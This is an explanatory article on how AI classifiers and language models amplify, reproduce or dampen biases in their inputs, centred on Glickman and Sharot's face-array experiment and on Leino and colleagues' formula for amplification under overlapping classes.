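# How AI systems amplify bias in their inputs, and how this is measured in perceptual and emotional classification

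## What it means for an AI system to amplify a bias

Bias amplification is the tendency of an AI system to return outputs that are more skewed than the data it learned from or the request it received. A system can also pass on a skew unchanged or weaken it, and much of the research tries to distinguish these cases. This work began with image classifiers. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that they exaggerated the link between gender and everyday activities in their training pictures. Psychologists took up the subject later. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people classified 53% of a balanced set of face arrays as "more sad", and a network trained on their answers classified 65% of such arrays that way.

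### Bias and random error

In ordinary speech, bias means prejudice, but in statistics it means systematic error, which pushes results in the same direction each time. Random error varies in direction and evens out over many cases. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines the bias of a measurement as an estimate of its systematic error. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, give the example of an opinion survey that reaches people only through their workplaces. It leaves out the unemployed, and so would a larger survey of the same kind.

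Accuracy alone gives little information about bias. In an invented example, two people sort 1,000 pictures, of which 500 show X and 500 show Y. Each makes 200 mistakes, so both are right 80% of the time. The first mistakes 100 Xs for Y and 100 Ys for X, so the totals are still 500 and 500 and there is no bias. The second mistakes 50 Xs for Y and 150 Ys for X, and so counts 600 Xs, a bias of 10 percentage points towards X. In general, the excess of Xs equals the number of Ys mistaken for X minus the number of Xs mistaken for Y. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, uses this rule to trace amplification back to the kinds of error a model makes.

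Label noise is inconsistency in the labels, in the form of mistakes that nothing in the pictures explains. For example, two people may label the same picture differently, or one person may label it differently on two days. Noisy labels may also be biased, but they don't have to lean either way.

The statistical sense of bias does not address whether a skew harms anyone. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) warn that this sense does not cover the full range of risks. Under US discrimination law, for instance, it also matters whether a seemingly neutral practice falls disproportionately on a protected group, which is a separate question from whether a measurement is inaccurate.

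### From labelled examples to an answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A developer trains it on labelled examples, such as pictures paired with the answers people gave. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings and computes a score for each possible label for a picture. A training procedure compares the scores with the person's label and adjusts the settings so that this label would have scored a little higher. It repeats this many thousands of times, moving to the next picture each time. The developer then tests the program on new pictures. Training treats the labels as correct, so if they are biased, a classifier that shares their bias will fit them better than one that does not.

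A classifier that produces scores needs a rule for turning them into labels. Suppose that the score for X runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the label is X. One rule is a decision threshold, which *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) describes as a fixed cut-off on the scores, above which the classifier returns the label. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes a hard decision, meaning that it returns the most probable label however narrow its lead, so every picture with a score of 0.55 is labelled X. Another rule is sampling, in which the classifier picks each label at random with its estimated probability, so about 55 out of 100 such pictures are labelled X and 45 are labelled Y. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) compares the two rules and notes that the labels from sampling match, on average, the overall class shares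 that the model estimated. Labels from hard decisions are not guaranteed to match those shares.

The threshold need not be 0.5. If wrongly returning X is four times as bad as missing a true X, the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) puts the right threshold at 0.8. The same classifier then returns fewer Xs, even though its scores haven't changed. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) tries a threshold chosen so that, on a set of sentences held back for tuning, the classifier applies a label to the same share of sentences as human annotators did. False labels and missed labels then cancel out in the total, though the classifier may still mislabel many individual sentences. A skew in a system's answers can therefore come from its scores or from the rule that converts them into answers, so a report of amplification that leaves out the rule is hard to interpret.

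### Reproduction, amplification, dampening and new biases

Input bias is systematic skew in what a system receives, whether training labels, training examples or a user's prompt. Output bias is systematic skew in what it returns, measured on the same scale. For example, a classifier could be trained on the labels of the person who called 600 of the 1,000 balanced pictures X, then tested on another 1,000 pictures, half of which show X. Three of the rows below show possible results. In the last row, the training labels had no overall lean.

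| Labels saying X | Answers saying X | Input bias | Output bias | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | +10 points | +10 points | reproduction |
| 60% | 75% | +10 points | +25 points | amplification |
| 60% | 52% | +10 points | +2 points | dampening |
| 50% | 58% | 0 | +8 points | new bias |

Whether a classifier amplifies a bias depends on the bias's direction as well as its size. A classifier that answered X only 35% of the time would be further from the true rate of 50% than its labels were, but in the opposite direction. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a reversal and uses "amplifies" only for an effect that is larger and has the same sign.

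Plečko applied these definitions to ten language models. The models wrote short stories about people of a given race, sex and age, and another model extracted facts from the stories, such as income or marijuana use. Plečko then compared the gaps between groups in the stories with those in US survey data, splitting each gap by the causal route that produced it. Of the effects that put a protected group at a disadvantage in reality, each model amplified 15% to 44% and reversed 7% to 44%. Dampening was the most common outcome for six of the ten models. One of the clearest reversals was of an effect that did not put a protected group at a disadvantage. With sex, age, education and income held constant, Black and Hispanic survey respondents were 3.8 percentage points less likely than white ones to use marijuana monthly, but in the stories written by Gemma 3 27B they were 4.3 points more likely.

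These results fit poorly with the broad claim in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), that studies typically find language models' biases to be exaggerated relative to the training data and the people who produced it. The results do not strictly contradict this claim, because Plečko compared the models with the population and not with their training text. But they are a reason to establish amplification case by case.

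The training data alone do not determine whether a model amplifies a bias. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports on image generators trained on celebrity photographs, 58.32% of which showed women. The basic model generated women and men in almost the same proportions as the training set, while models with more layers generated a larger share of women than the training set contained. A shallow model with about as many parameters as the deepest one behaved much like the basic model, which suggests that depth, not size, caused the amplification in that experiment.

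New biases are harder to demonstrate because researchers must show that the skew was absent from the input. Marin-Llobet and colleagues mention that language models prefer text written by language models, and infer that this preference probably did not come from the training data. They also cite stronger evidence from selection tasks in which the social groups were new to the models and the researchers controlled the candidates' quality. The models still came to favour some groups, which neither an existing prejudice nor a real difference between the groups could explain. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found something similar with social proof, the tendency to follow what others do. ChatGPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of other people's behaviour even when that behaviour clearly revealed nothing about what those people preferred.

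### The baseline

A claim of amplification requires a measure of the input, a measure of the output on the same scale, and a baseline distribution to compare the outputs with. The baseline in the table was the true distribution, in which half the pictures show X. The conclusion depends on this baseline. If 75% of the pictures had really shown X, the labels, at 60%, would have undercounted X by 15 points, and a classifier that answered X 75% of the time would have corrected that undercount.

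When the correct answers are unknown, researchers use other baselines: the training data, population statistics, or parity, meaning equal shares for all groups. Each can be defended, but they often lead to different conclusions. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) scored one set of a language model's guesses about pronouns and occupations, and found amplification relative to equal shares but none relative to US labour statistics. The training data are the most common baseline. Using them requires assuming, as Zhao and colleagues state explicitly, that the test cases have the same make-up as the training cases. Otherwise, a higher share of X in the answers might just mean that the test contained more Xs.

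The reported size of the amplification also depends on the unit. A move from 60% to 75% can correctly be described as a rise of 15 points, an output bias two and a half times the input bias, or a 25% increase in answers of X. *BRIDGE the Gap* subtracts the disparity between groups in the data from the disparity in the model's predictions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses a ratio that compares how often predictions fall on one group and on another, and reports that a simple statistical model amplified the racial disparity in its training data by 20.58%. Such figures have to be converted to one scale before they can be ranked.

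### Why laboratories use faces and moving dots

The training data in that last study came from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. True answers are hard to establish outside the laboratory. In this field, labels typically come from arrest records, which reflect where the police look as well as who offends. The outcome also lies in the future, and Wang and Russakovsky point out that of two people with identical records, one may reoffend and the other may not. They examined the predictions of COMPAS itself and found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold, but a large racial gap in how often the tool wrongly marked people as high risk. This result and the 20.58% come from different models and use different scales, so both can be correct. Neither measures how far the predictions are from what people actually do.

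Hiring has the same difficulty because, as Schwartz and colleagues observe, nobody can measure "employment suitability" directly. Developers instead use proxies such as time spent in earlier jobs, which may count against applicants who lacked reliable transport. A lender has repayment records only for the borrowers it accepted, so it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid their loans.

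In one of Glickman and Sharot's laboratory tasks, participants see 100 moving dots and estimate what percentage are moving to the right. The researchers set the true percentage, so a participant's bias is their average answer minus the average true value.

Glickman and Sharot used a series of 50 images that blend a very sad and a very happy photograph of the same person, ranked from 1 (entirely sad) to 50 (entirely happy). An array consists of 12 such faces and is "more sad" if their average rank is below 25.5. For every array, the researchers also made a mirror image by subtracting each rank from 51, so that a face ranked 44 was replaced by one ranked 7. Every happy array therefore has a sad counterpart, and exactly half of all arrays are more sad. Anyone who answers "more sad" 53% of the time has a bias of 3 points, whether the baseline is the correct rate or an even split, because both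 are 50%. The experimenter can also keep the pictures and replace the human labels with correct ones to see whether a skew in the classifier goes away. The task is artificial, however, since people outside a laboratory rarely have to average twelve faces in half a second.

The right answer in such a task is the proportions in which two photographs were mixed. These correspond well to what viewers see. When participants rated the faces one at a time, the ranks accounted for 84% of the variation in their ratings. But the proportions do not measure what the person in the photograph felt. People smile out of politeness and keep a straight face in grief, and an expression may not reveal either state. Labels on ordinary photographs record how an annotator read the face. Dehdashtian and colleagues similarly describe the gender and race labels in image collections as proxies based on annotators'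 perceptions. When a system trained on such photographs returns "angry" more often for one group than its training labels did, researchers can show that it has exaggerated the annotators' readings, but the photographs may not show whether those people were angry.

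## Faces judged happy or sad: a 53% bias becomes 65%

In their first experiment, Glickman and Sharot collected people's judgements of arrays of faces, then used them to train a neural network and another group of people. The network became far more biased than the judgements it was trained on, while the people stayed close to theirs. New participants who later saw the network's answers drifted towards them, but the network had already amplified the bias by then.

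### The arrays and the measure

The two photographs used to make the 50 blended faces came from the Ekman gallery, a collection of pictures of emotional expressions. The researchers who made the blends matched features such as the corners of the mouth and the centres of the eyes, then moved in equal steps from one photograph to the other. To build an array, Glickman and Sharot drew 12 ranks at random, with repeats allowed. They built 50 arrays this way for each participant, then added the mirror image of each. They redrew any array that averaged exactly 25.5, which is neither sad nor happy.

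The task is hard because the faces are drawn at random. A single face can have any rank from 1 to 50, but in an array of 12 the high and low ranks largely cancel out. By the usual formula for the spread of an average, about two-thirds of arrays have a mean rank between 21 and 30, close to the dividing line. Participants saw each array for 500 milliseconds and then said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy.

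To measure bias, Glickman and Sharot coded each "more sad" answer as 1 and each "more happy" answer as 0, took the average, and subtracted one half:

Bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

Each C is the code for one answer, and n is the number of answers. Someone who calls 56 of 100 arrays more sad has a bias of 0.56 − 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points towards sad. Calling only 45 of them more sad gives a bias of −0.05, or 5 percentage points towards happy.

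The amount by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds one half is a fair measure of bias only because exactly half the arrays are sad. Even someone who got every array wrong would have a bias of zero, because opposite errors cancel out. The maximum bias is 0.5, for someone who answers "more sad" every time.

Glickman and Sharot also measured the human participants' bias with a psychometric function, a curve showing how often people answer "more sad" as the average rank of the array changes. An unbiased person's curve crosses 50% at a rank of 25.5, and a bias shifts the crossing point. This measure gave similar results.

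### How 50 people answered

The first group was 50 people recruited online, who each judged 100 arrays for an hourly rate and a bonus for good performance. Together they called 2,654 of the 5,000 arrays (53.08%) more sad, a bias of about 3 points. Glickman and Sharot used a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large. This happened about 17 times in 1,000 (P = 0.017). The 95% confidence interval ran from 51% to 56%. A lean towards sadness also fits earlier studies, in which people who saw an ambiguous expression only briefly tended to read it as negative.

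Most of the bias came from the first of the session's four blocks, in which participants answered "more sad" 56.72% of the time, compared with 51.87% in the other three. The 53% is therefore an average of an early bias of nearly 7 points and a later one of less than 2. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people corrected their bias as they went along. Two later groups of 50, who judged 150 arrays before seeing anyone else's answers, showed a similar drop, from 52.23% and 53.67% in the first block to 49.23% and 49.87% in the blocks after it, which is almost no bias. The training set mixed early and late labels, and nothing in the pictures showed which labels came from someone's first few minutes.

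The bias was also small compared with the number of ordinary mistakes. Only 63% of the answers were correct, so a training set made from these 5,000 labels would contain roughly 1,850 wrong ones. The 3-point bias implies that people called about 1,000 happy arrays sad and about 850 sad arrays happy.

### The network trained on their answers

Glickman and Sharot used a convolutional neural network, a common type of program for classifying pictures. Its first layers scan the picture with small filters that each respond to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. This network had five convolutional layers, with 32 filters in the first and 512 in the fifth, followed by three layers that produced the classification. Training included dropout, which disables a random half of a layer's units at each step to make it harder for the network to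 memorise individual pictures.

The network was trained on the 5,000 arrays, with the participants' answers as labels, and tested on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. It classified 196 of the 300 as more sad, or 65.33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 71%. One later comparison in the paper gives the rate as 65.13%, which is probably a misprint, since no whole number of arrays out of 300 produces it. The output bias was 15 points, about five times the input bias of 3 points.

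This network's input bias is known exactly, because its training set contained 2,654 "more sad" labels. The 65% is an estimate, and its confidence interval is about as wide as one would expect from testing a single trained network on 300 arrays. The interval does not show how much the rate would change if someone retrained the network from different starting settings, which can matter a good deal when the labels are this noisy. It is somewhat reassuring that Glickman and Sharot obtained similar results with other network designs, including ResNet50, a much deeper standard network.

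The network was slightly more accurate than the people whose judgments it learned from, at about 66% against 63%, but its mistakes leaned more toward "sad". An accuracy of 66% means 102 errors on 300 arrays. To give 196 "more sad" answers with that many errors, the network must have called 74 of the 150 happy arrays sad and 28 of the 150 sad arrays happy. Its error rates were therefore 49% on happy arrays and 19% on sad ones, compared with about 40% and 34% for people. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this increase in bias.

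### Four sets of labels for the same task

A network might favour "more sad" because of something in the pictures or in its own design, rather than because of people's answers. To test this, Glickman and Sharot also trained the network on three other sets of labels. The first was the correct answers. The second was the correct answers with 3% of the labels switched, so that 53% were "more sad". The third was random, except that again 53% were "more sad". The table compares these with the human labels. The bias columns give percentage points towards "more sad", as rounded by Glickman and Sharot.

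| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias of labels | Network's accuracy | Network's agreement with the type of label it learned from | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers, 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 92% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 69% | 15 |
| Random, with a 3-point lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 53% | 50 |

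The first row largely rules out the pictures and the network's design as the source of the bias. Trained on correct labels, the network classified 96% of the arrays correctly, even though most were near the boundary between happy and sad, and it had almost no bias, so the pictures contained the information needed to do the task well.

In the other three rows, the labels had the same 3-point bias, but the network's bias ranged from 3 to 50 points. The network reproduced the bias when the labels were nearly all correct and amplified it when they were noisy. With random labels, it classified every array as more sad, which is a bias of 50 points, the maximum on this scale.

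Glickman and Sharot's explanation is that favouring the more common label can help a network predict the labels it learns from. This adds little when the pictures predict the labels almost perfectly, but it helps more when the labels are noisy and the pictures predict them badly. Random labels are the extreme case. The pictures are then useless, so the best strategy is to give the more common label every time, which is right 53% of the time. The table shows the same figure for the network's agreement with its labels.

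A network that had learned only that 53% of labels are "more sad" would have answered "more sad" about 53% of the time if it sampled its answers in that proportion. The 100% in the last row results from hard decisions, in which the network always gives the label with the higher score.

The row for participants' answers gives a further hint that the network learned how people answer as well as what the faces show. The network agreed with people's labels, which it was trained to match, 69% of the time. A perfect judge of the faces would have agreed with them only about 63% of the time, since that is how often people were right. With 300 test arrays, this six-point gap is only suggestive.

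The four conditions support the explanation but don't completely isolate it. The errors in the switched and random labels are unrelated to the pictures. Human errors probably do depend on the pictures, since people presumably go wrong more often on arrays near the dividing line, and some may be swayed by one very sad or very happy face. The step from 3 points to 15 therefore reflects a change in the kind of error as well as the amount. A cleaner test would switch 10%, 20% and 30% of the correct answers at random while holding the overall lean at 3 points, to show whether the network's bias rises steadily with the noise.

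The table also lacks a condition with noisy but unbiased labels. A network trained on such labels might still develop an accidental bias in either direction. Without knowing how large these accidental biases are, it is hard to say how much of the 15 points came from the 3-point bias in the labels. Other network designs gave similar results, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an accident. Training a network on labels with a 3-point bias towards "more happy" would be a more direct test, since the network's bias should then switch to "more happy" too.

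### People trained on other people's answers

Noisy, slightly biased labels might make people more biased, as they did the network, so Glickman and Sharot put a second group of 50 people in the network's place. These participants first judged arrays on their own, as the first group had. They then saw 100 arrays, each followed for two seconds by the answer a member of the first group had given. The researchers chose two answers from each of the first group's 50 members, keeping the accuracy and bias of the selection within 1 percentage point of the full set. A running count of "more sad" and "more happy" answers appeared at the bottom of the screen. On a fifth of the trials, participants had to report the answer they had just seen, and the researchers excluded 14 people who got more than 10% of these reports wrong.

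After this training, each participant judged ten new arrays alone. They classified 54.8% of the arrays as more sad. That is significantly more than half (P = 0.007), but not significantly different from the first group's 53.08% (P = 0.43), and well below the network's 65%. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people, unlike the network, did not amplify the bias.

The difference between the people and the network is reliable, because their confidence intervals (52% to 58% for the people, 60% to 71% for the network) don't overlap. The paper apparently contains a misprint, though. It gives a confidence interval of 1.3 to 7 points for the difference, which is about 10 points, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

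The claim that people did not amplify the bias is weaker. Ten test arrays per person make 500 answers, and the interval for the difference between the two human groups runs from −2 to +6 points. The data are compatible with no amplification, but also with people ending up with three times the bias they were shown. That would be a substantial effect, though smaller than the network's.

The size of the increase also depends on the comparison. Before the ten test arrays, these participants had judged 100 arrays and watched 100 more. In the first group, the bias had fallen to less than 2 points after a single block, and in the two later groups it had disappeared. Compared with practised judges, 54.8% looks like an increase of 3 to 5 points. Participants may have picked up a lean from the answers they watched, or going back to judging alone may have revived the bias that people show at the start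 of a session. Comparing their results with the first group's overall average, which includes its unpractised first block, cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing them with the same participants' answers just before the training would be more informative.

The network also learned from more data, 5,000 labelled arrays compared with 100 for each person. The tasks differed too, because training adjusts a network to predict labels, whereas the participants only had to watch. Glickman and Sharot addressed both differences in supplementary experiments. They report that the gap remained when people and the network learned from identical data, and that the results were similar when people earned a reward for predicting other participants' answers. These checks make it less likely that the amount of data or passive watching explains the gap.

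Neither check removes a more basic difference between the participants and the network. Adults have looked at faces all their lives, so a participant could ignore the labels and still do the task, whereas the network had to learn it from the labels. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge this, calling the human result unsurprising because the second group's natural bias was probably the same as the bias in the answers they watched, and because people also draw on previous experience and expectations. A rate near 53% would therefore appear whether people had learned the bias faithfully or learned nothing. Showing participants answers that leaned towards "more happy" would distinguish the two. If their own answers still leaned towards sad, the training had little effect on them.

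Research on language learning partly avoids the problem of prior experience by teaching people invented languages. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reviews several such experiments. In one, by Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott, adults learned a small language with two plural markers, "fip" and "tay", which varied unpredictably. Most participants roughly reproduced this variability in their own use, which agrees with Glickman and Sharot's result. But when each person's output became the next person's lesson, the unpredictability gradually disappeared, because each learner slightly overused one marker with certain nouns and the next learner exaggerated the pattern. After five rounds, some chains of learners had dropped one marker altogether, but more often both survived and each noun was used with only one of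 them.

A weak tendency to amplify can therefore be undetectable in a single round of learning but have large effects over several. Glickman and Sharot's second group represents one round, with ten answers per person. The more common outcome in the language experiment also shows that a single overall share may not reveal amplification. If half the nouns always take "fip" and the other half always take "tay", the two markers are equally common overall, even though the choice for each noun has become completely one-sided.

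People also don't always reproduce what they learn. Smith and colleagues describe experiments by Hudson Kam and Newport in which six-year-olds tended to keep one form and drop the others, while adults were more likely to preserve the variation. Adults also simplify more when the input is both unpredictable and complex, and far more when they have reason to treat the variation as a speaker's mistakes. So how learners interpret the examples matters. Glickman and Sharot told their participants that the responses were other people's, which a person may reasonably discount, whereas training a network on the same responses treats each one as correct.

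Smith and colleagues also point out that learning from several people at once can hide individual quirks. If one speaker overuses "fip" for giraffes and another overuses it for cows, their pooled output may look evenly mixed. In the face experiment, the second group and the network both learned from 50 people at once. Pooling would have averaged out habits peculiar to one person, but not a lean towards sadness that many shared.

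### One face, one task

The experiment shows that a network can amplify a small human bias under controlled conditions, and that labels with the same overall bias can lead to very different results. It does not show how often this happens elsewhere. All the faces belonged to one person, so the images did not include differences between people's features, ages or ways of smiling. There were only two possible answers, and the arrays clustered near the line between them. The labels were wrong 37% of the time, which is much more than many developers would accept, although labels for tasks that depend on subjective impressions can be nearly as noisy. A larger system already trained on millions of other pictures might depend less on a few thousand noisy labels, as the human participants did.

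The experiment appears to have had no independent replication, reanalysis or published comment in 2025 or 2026. The PubMed entry for Glickman and Sharot's paper, published online in December 2024 and in the February 2025 issue of *Nature Human Behaviour*, has no linked comment or correction, though that is weak evidence that none exists. Because the data are public, other researchers could test some of the missing conditions with little effort. For example, they could leave out the first-block labels, which would lower the input bias to under 2 points, and see whether the network's bias also falls.

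A later study, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026), tested whether language models share human biases about faces. Lehr and colleagues showed pairs of computer-generated faces to four models that can process images. The faces differed in features that lead people to see someone as more or less competent or trustworthy, impressions with little or no basis in fact. In one experiment, GPT-4o made 600 choices about which of two faces looked more competent, or more incompetent. The researchers compared how often the models' choices matched the typical human judgement with the 50% expected by chance. All four models showed the human bias, and the three newer ones usually showed it more strongly than GPT-4o.

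Bias is again measured by how far a share exceeds one half, but here only in the model's output. A model that picks the competent-looking face 90% of the time would be amplifying human bias if people picked that face 70% of the time, but only reproducing it if they also picked it 90% of the time. Distinguishing the two would require people's choices on the same pairs. Even then, the comparison would be with human judgement in general, because the bias in the text and images these models learned from is unknown, whereas Glickman and Sharot could count every label.

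## Why the most accurate guess can exaggerate a skew

Suppose a coin lands heads 53% of the time and someone has to guess each toss. As with the random labels in the face experiment, the best strategy is to give the more common answer every time, which is right 53% of the time. The guesses are then 100% heads, which is 50 points above an even split, while the coin itself is only 3 points above.

The guesser could instead use sampling, saying heads on a random 53% of tosses. That would reproduce the coin's skew, but the guesser would be right only 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2% of the time. Guessing heads every time, called a hard decision, is more accurate because heads is the better guess on every toss. Accuracy counts each guess separately, so it includes no penalty for always giving the same answer.

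### How people guess

Maximising means always choosing the most likely option, while probability matching means choosing each option about as often as it occurs. People often match when maximising would serve them better. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, paid adults to predict which of two or three shapes would be correct on each of 240 trials. Where one shape was correct on 70% of trials, maximising would be right that often, while matching between two shapes would be right on only 58%. Participants chose the best shape about 70% of the time in the first quarter of the session and more often after that. They moved towards maximising faster with three shapes than with two. Guinea baboons, which earned food for correct answers, maximised in both versions.

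Saldana and colleagues suggest that people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, and that they give up sooner when a third option makes the search harder. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* instead attributes matching to people trying out the other option and giving extra weight to recent outcomes.

In these experiments, people can learn only the frequencies. A picture of a face also provides evidence, but people could still match their answers to the probabilities. Someone who thinks an array is 70% likely to be sad might answer "sad" 70% of the time. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested this by secretly repeating trials in a task with faint black and white spots. A person who matches should often change their answer when a hard trial is repeated,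 because each answer is partly random. Three practised observers were more consistent than matching allows. The results for 21 beginners ruled out pure matching, but not matching combined with noise in perception.

The participants in the face experiment were closer to the beginners, and each array had only one human answer, so it is unclear whether they matched or saw the arrays imprecisely. Either way, their answers would vary more than hard decisions based on the same evidence.

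### The best classifier for overlapping classes

Most classification tasks lie between the coin, where there is no evidence, and a task with perfect evidence. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how much a classifier amplifies in between. They define bias amplification as the average difference between prediction and label:

B = E[h(x) − y]

Here x is the input, y is its label, h(x) is the classifier's prediction, and E means the average over all cases. Both y and h(x) are either 0 or 1. For the coin, with heads as 1, always guessing heads gives B = 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, and guessing heads at random 53% of the time gives B = 0. Leino and colleagues say that a training method has a systematic bias only if B differs from zero on average over many training sets, so a single trained network is not enough to establish one.

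Their main result concerns two classes whose features follow bell curves. The curves have different centres but the same spread, and within a class the features vary independently. The best possible classifier then combines the features into one score and applies a cutoff. Its amplification is

B = 1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2)

where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D. The symbols have these meanings:

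- p is the share of cases in class 1, the more common class.
- D is the distance between the centres of the two classes, in units of their spread (the Mahalanobis distance). A small D means that the classes overlap heavily and the evidence is weak.
- Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.
- β is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

Φ(β + D/2) is the share of class 0 that falls below the cutoff and is correctly labeled 0, and Φ(β − D/2) is the share of class 1 that falls below it and is wrongly labeled 0. Weighting each share by the relative size of its class and adding the results gives the share of all cases labeled 0. Subtracting that total from 1 gives the share labeled 1, and subtracting p from that gives the excess.

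If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero, the cutoff sits at the midpoint and there is no amplification. Otherwise the cutoff moves towards the rarer class, and further when D is small. With 53% of cases in class 1, the odds before any evidence are 53 to 47, or 1.13 to 1. A case must therefore look more than 1.13 times as typical of class 0 as of class 1 before 0 becomes the better answer. Nearly every member of class 0 passes this test when the classes are far apart, but few do when the classes overlap heavily, and the rest receive the more common label. In one of Leino and colleagues' examples, three-quarters of cases belong to class 1 and D is 0.5, and the classifier predicts class 1 almost every time.

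They also checked the formula on four real datasets, using a simple classifier that makes the same assumptions. The classifier overpredicted the more common class by 12 points for drug use, 8 for diabetes, 4 for forged banknotes and 2 for breast tumours. Putting each dataset's values of p and D into the formula gives about 17, 9, 1 and 3 points. The formula therefore separates the large effects from the small ones, but is not exact.

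Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable because the classifier in the formula already makes as few errors as possible. A developer could move the decision threshold until the predicted shares match the labels, as researchers have done with image classifiers, but this would add more errors than it removed. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, though. If the labels are biased, as in the face experiment, removing the amplification could make a classifier more accurate about the faces even as it agreed less often with the labels.

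### Too much weight on weak features

Amplification can also come from imperfect training, in which case removing it need not reduce accuracy. Leino and colleagues studied classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. These classifiers learn their weights by gradient descent, a common method that adjusts them in small steps to reduce error. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent tends to give too much weight to weak features, which only slightly favour one class over the other. If most weak features favour the same class, their combined influence makes the classifier assign too many cases to it.

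To isolate this effect, the researchers generated artificial data in which the two classes were equally common, so the formula predicts no amplification. Each class had one strong feature, and all the weak features favoured class 1. Classifiers trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples predicted class 1 too often and put too much weight on the weak features. Both errors grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more examples. Other training methods produced less bias on the same kind of data, which suggests that gradient descent causes the bias.

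The most effective remedy tested keeps only the features with the most influence in each direction. It searches for the number of features that minimizes bias without reducing accuracy on the training data. In a deep network, the method works on the last layer, whose inputs are features computed by earlier layers. For a network that predicted whether celebrity photographs carried the label "attractive", it reduced bias from 7.7 points to 0.2 and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. For a simpler classifier trained on prostate data, bias fell from 47.3 points to 10.0 and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%.

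These results show that much of the amplification was avoidable, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Only 50.2% of the features in the celebrity network and 44.4% in the prostate data favoured the more common label, so neither had the large surplus of such features that the explanation seems to require. In artificial data where 99.9% of the features favoured one class, the same remedy of dropping features only reduced the bias from 24.1 points to 23.6. A standard technique that shrinks weights towards zero reduced it to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%. Dropping features may therefore work partly for other reasons, such as leaving the classifier less noise to fit.

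### Applying the formula to the faces

The formula from Leino and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much amplification to expect in the later face experiment. Here class 1 is "more sad", with p = 0.53. The estimate assumes that the pictures provide bell-shaped evidence about which answer a person gave, and that the network uses this evidence as well as possible. The strength of the evidence can then be measured by the accuracy it would allow if both answers were equally common, which is Φ(D/2).

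People's answers matched the true emotion 63% of the time, so a reasonable first estimate is that the pictures predict those answers with 63% accuracy. That makes D about 0.66 and puts the cutoff at β = −0.18, for which the formula gives a "more sad" share of 57.6%. The table shows the same calculation for other strengths of evidence, next to the network's results where a corresponding condition exists.

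| Accuracy the evidence allows | D | "More sad" share from the formula | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.76 | 53.0% | 53% (3% of labels switched) |
| 69% | 0.99 | 55.4% | |
| 63% | 0.66 | 57.6% | 65% (participants' answers) |
| 56% | 0.30 | 65.6% | |
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% (random labels) |

The formula reproduces the overall pattern, but at this strength of evidence it predicts 57.6%, only 4.6 points above 53%, while the network's share was about 12 points above. The formula accounts for little more than a third of the rise, and its prediction is below the network's confidence interval of 60% to 71%.

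In this model, a developer could also remove the amplification while losing almost no accuracy. The best classifier would agree with 63.2% of the labels, compared with 63.0% for one with its cutoff at the midpoint.

### Switched labels and memorised noise

The agreement in the 97% row is partly a coincidence. In the formula, 53% of the cases really belong to class 1, but in the experiment exactly half the arrays were sad, and Glickman and Sharot created the lean by switching labels. If they switched the labels of randomly chosen happy arrays, about 6% of happy arrays had the wrong label. "More happy" would still be the best answer for every happy array, so an ideal classifier would classify 50% of the arrays as more sad. The network classified 53% that way. The difference is about nine arrays out of 300, and the network already had a 1-point bias when its labels were correct, so this is only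 weak evidence that it reproduced the switched labels.

Some networks do reproduce random errors in this way. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to sort pictures into animals and objects after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects, which corrupted 3% of all labels. An ideal classifier would still call every cat an animal. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, but the relabelling had little effect on how it classified other animals.

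Nakkiran and Bansal trained the network until it made no errors on its training pictures, so it fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, shows why this reproduces the proportion of wrong labels. If 30% of the training cats are labelled "object", then about 30% of new cats will have one of these as their closest match and get the same label. The classifier gives each cat a single definite label, but across many cats the labels look as if they were sampled at random in the training proportions. The effect disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the network had fitted all the labels.

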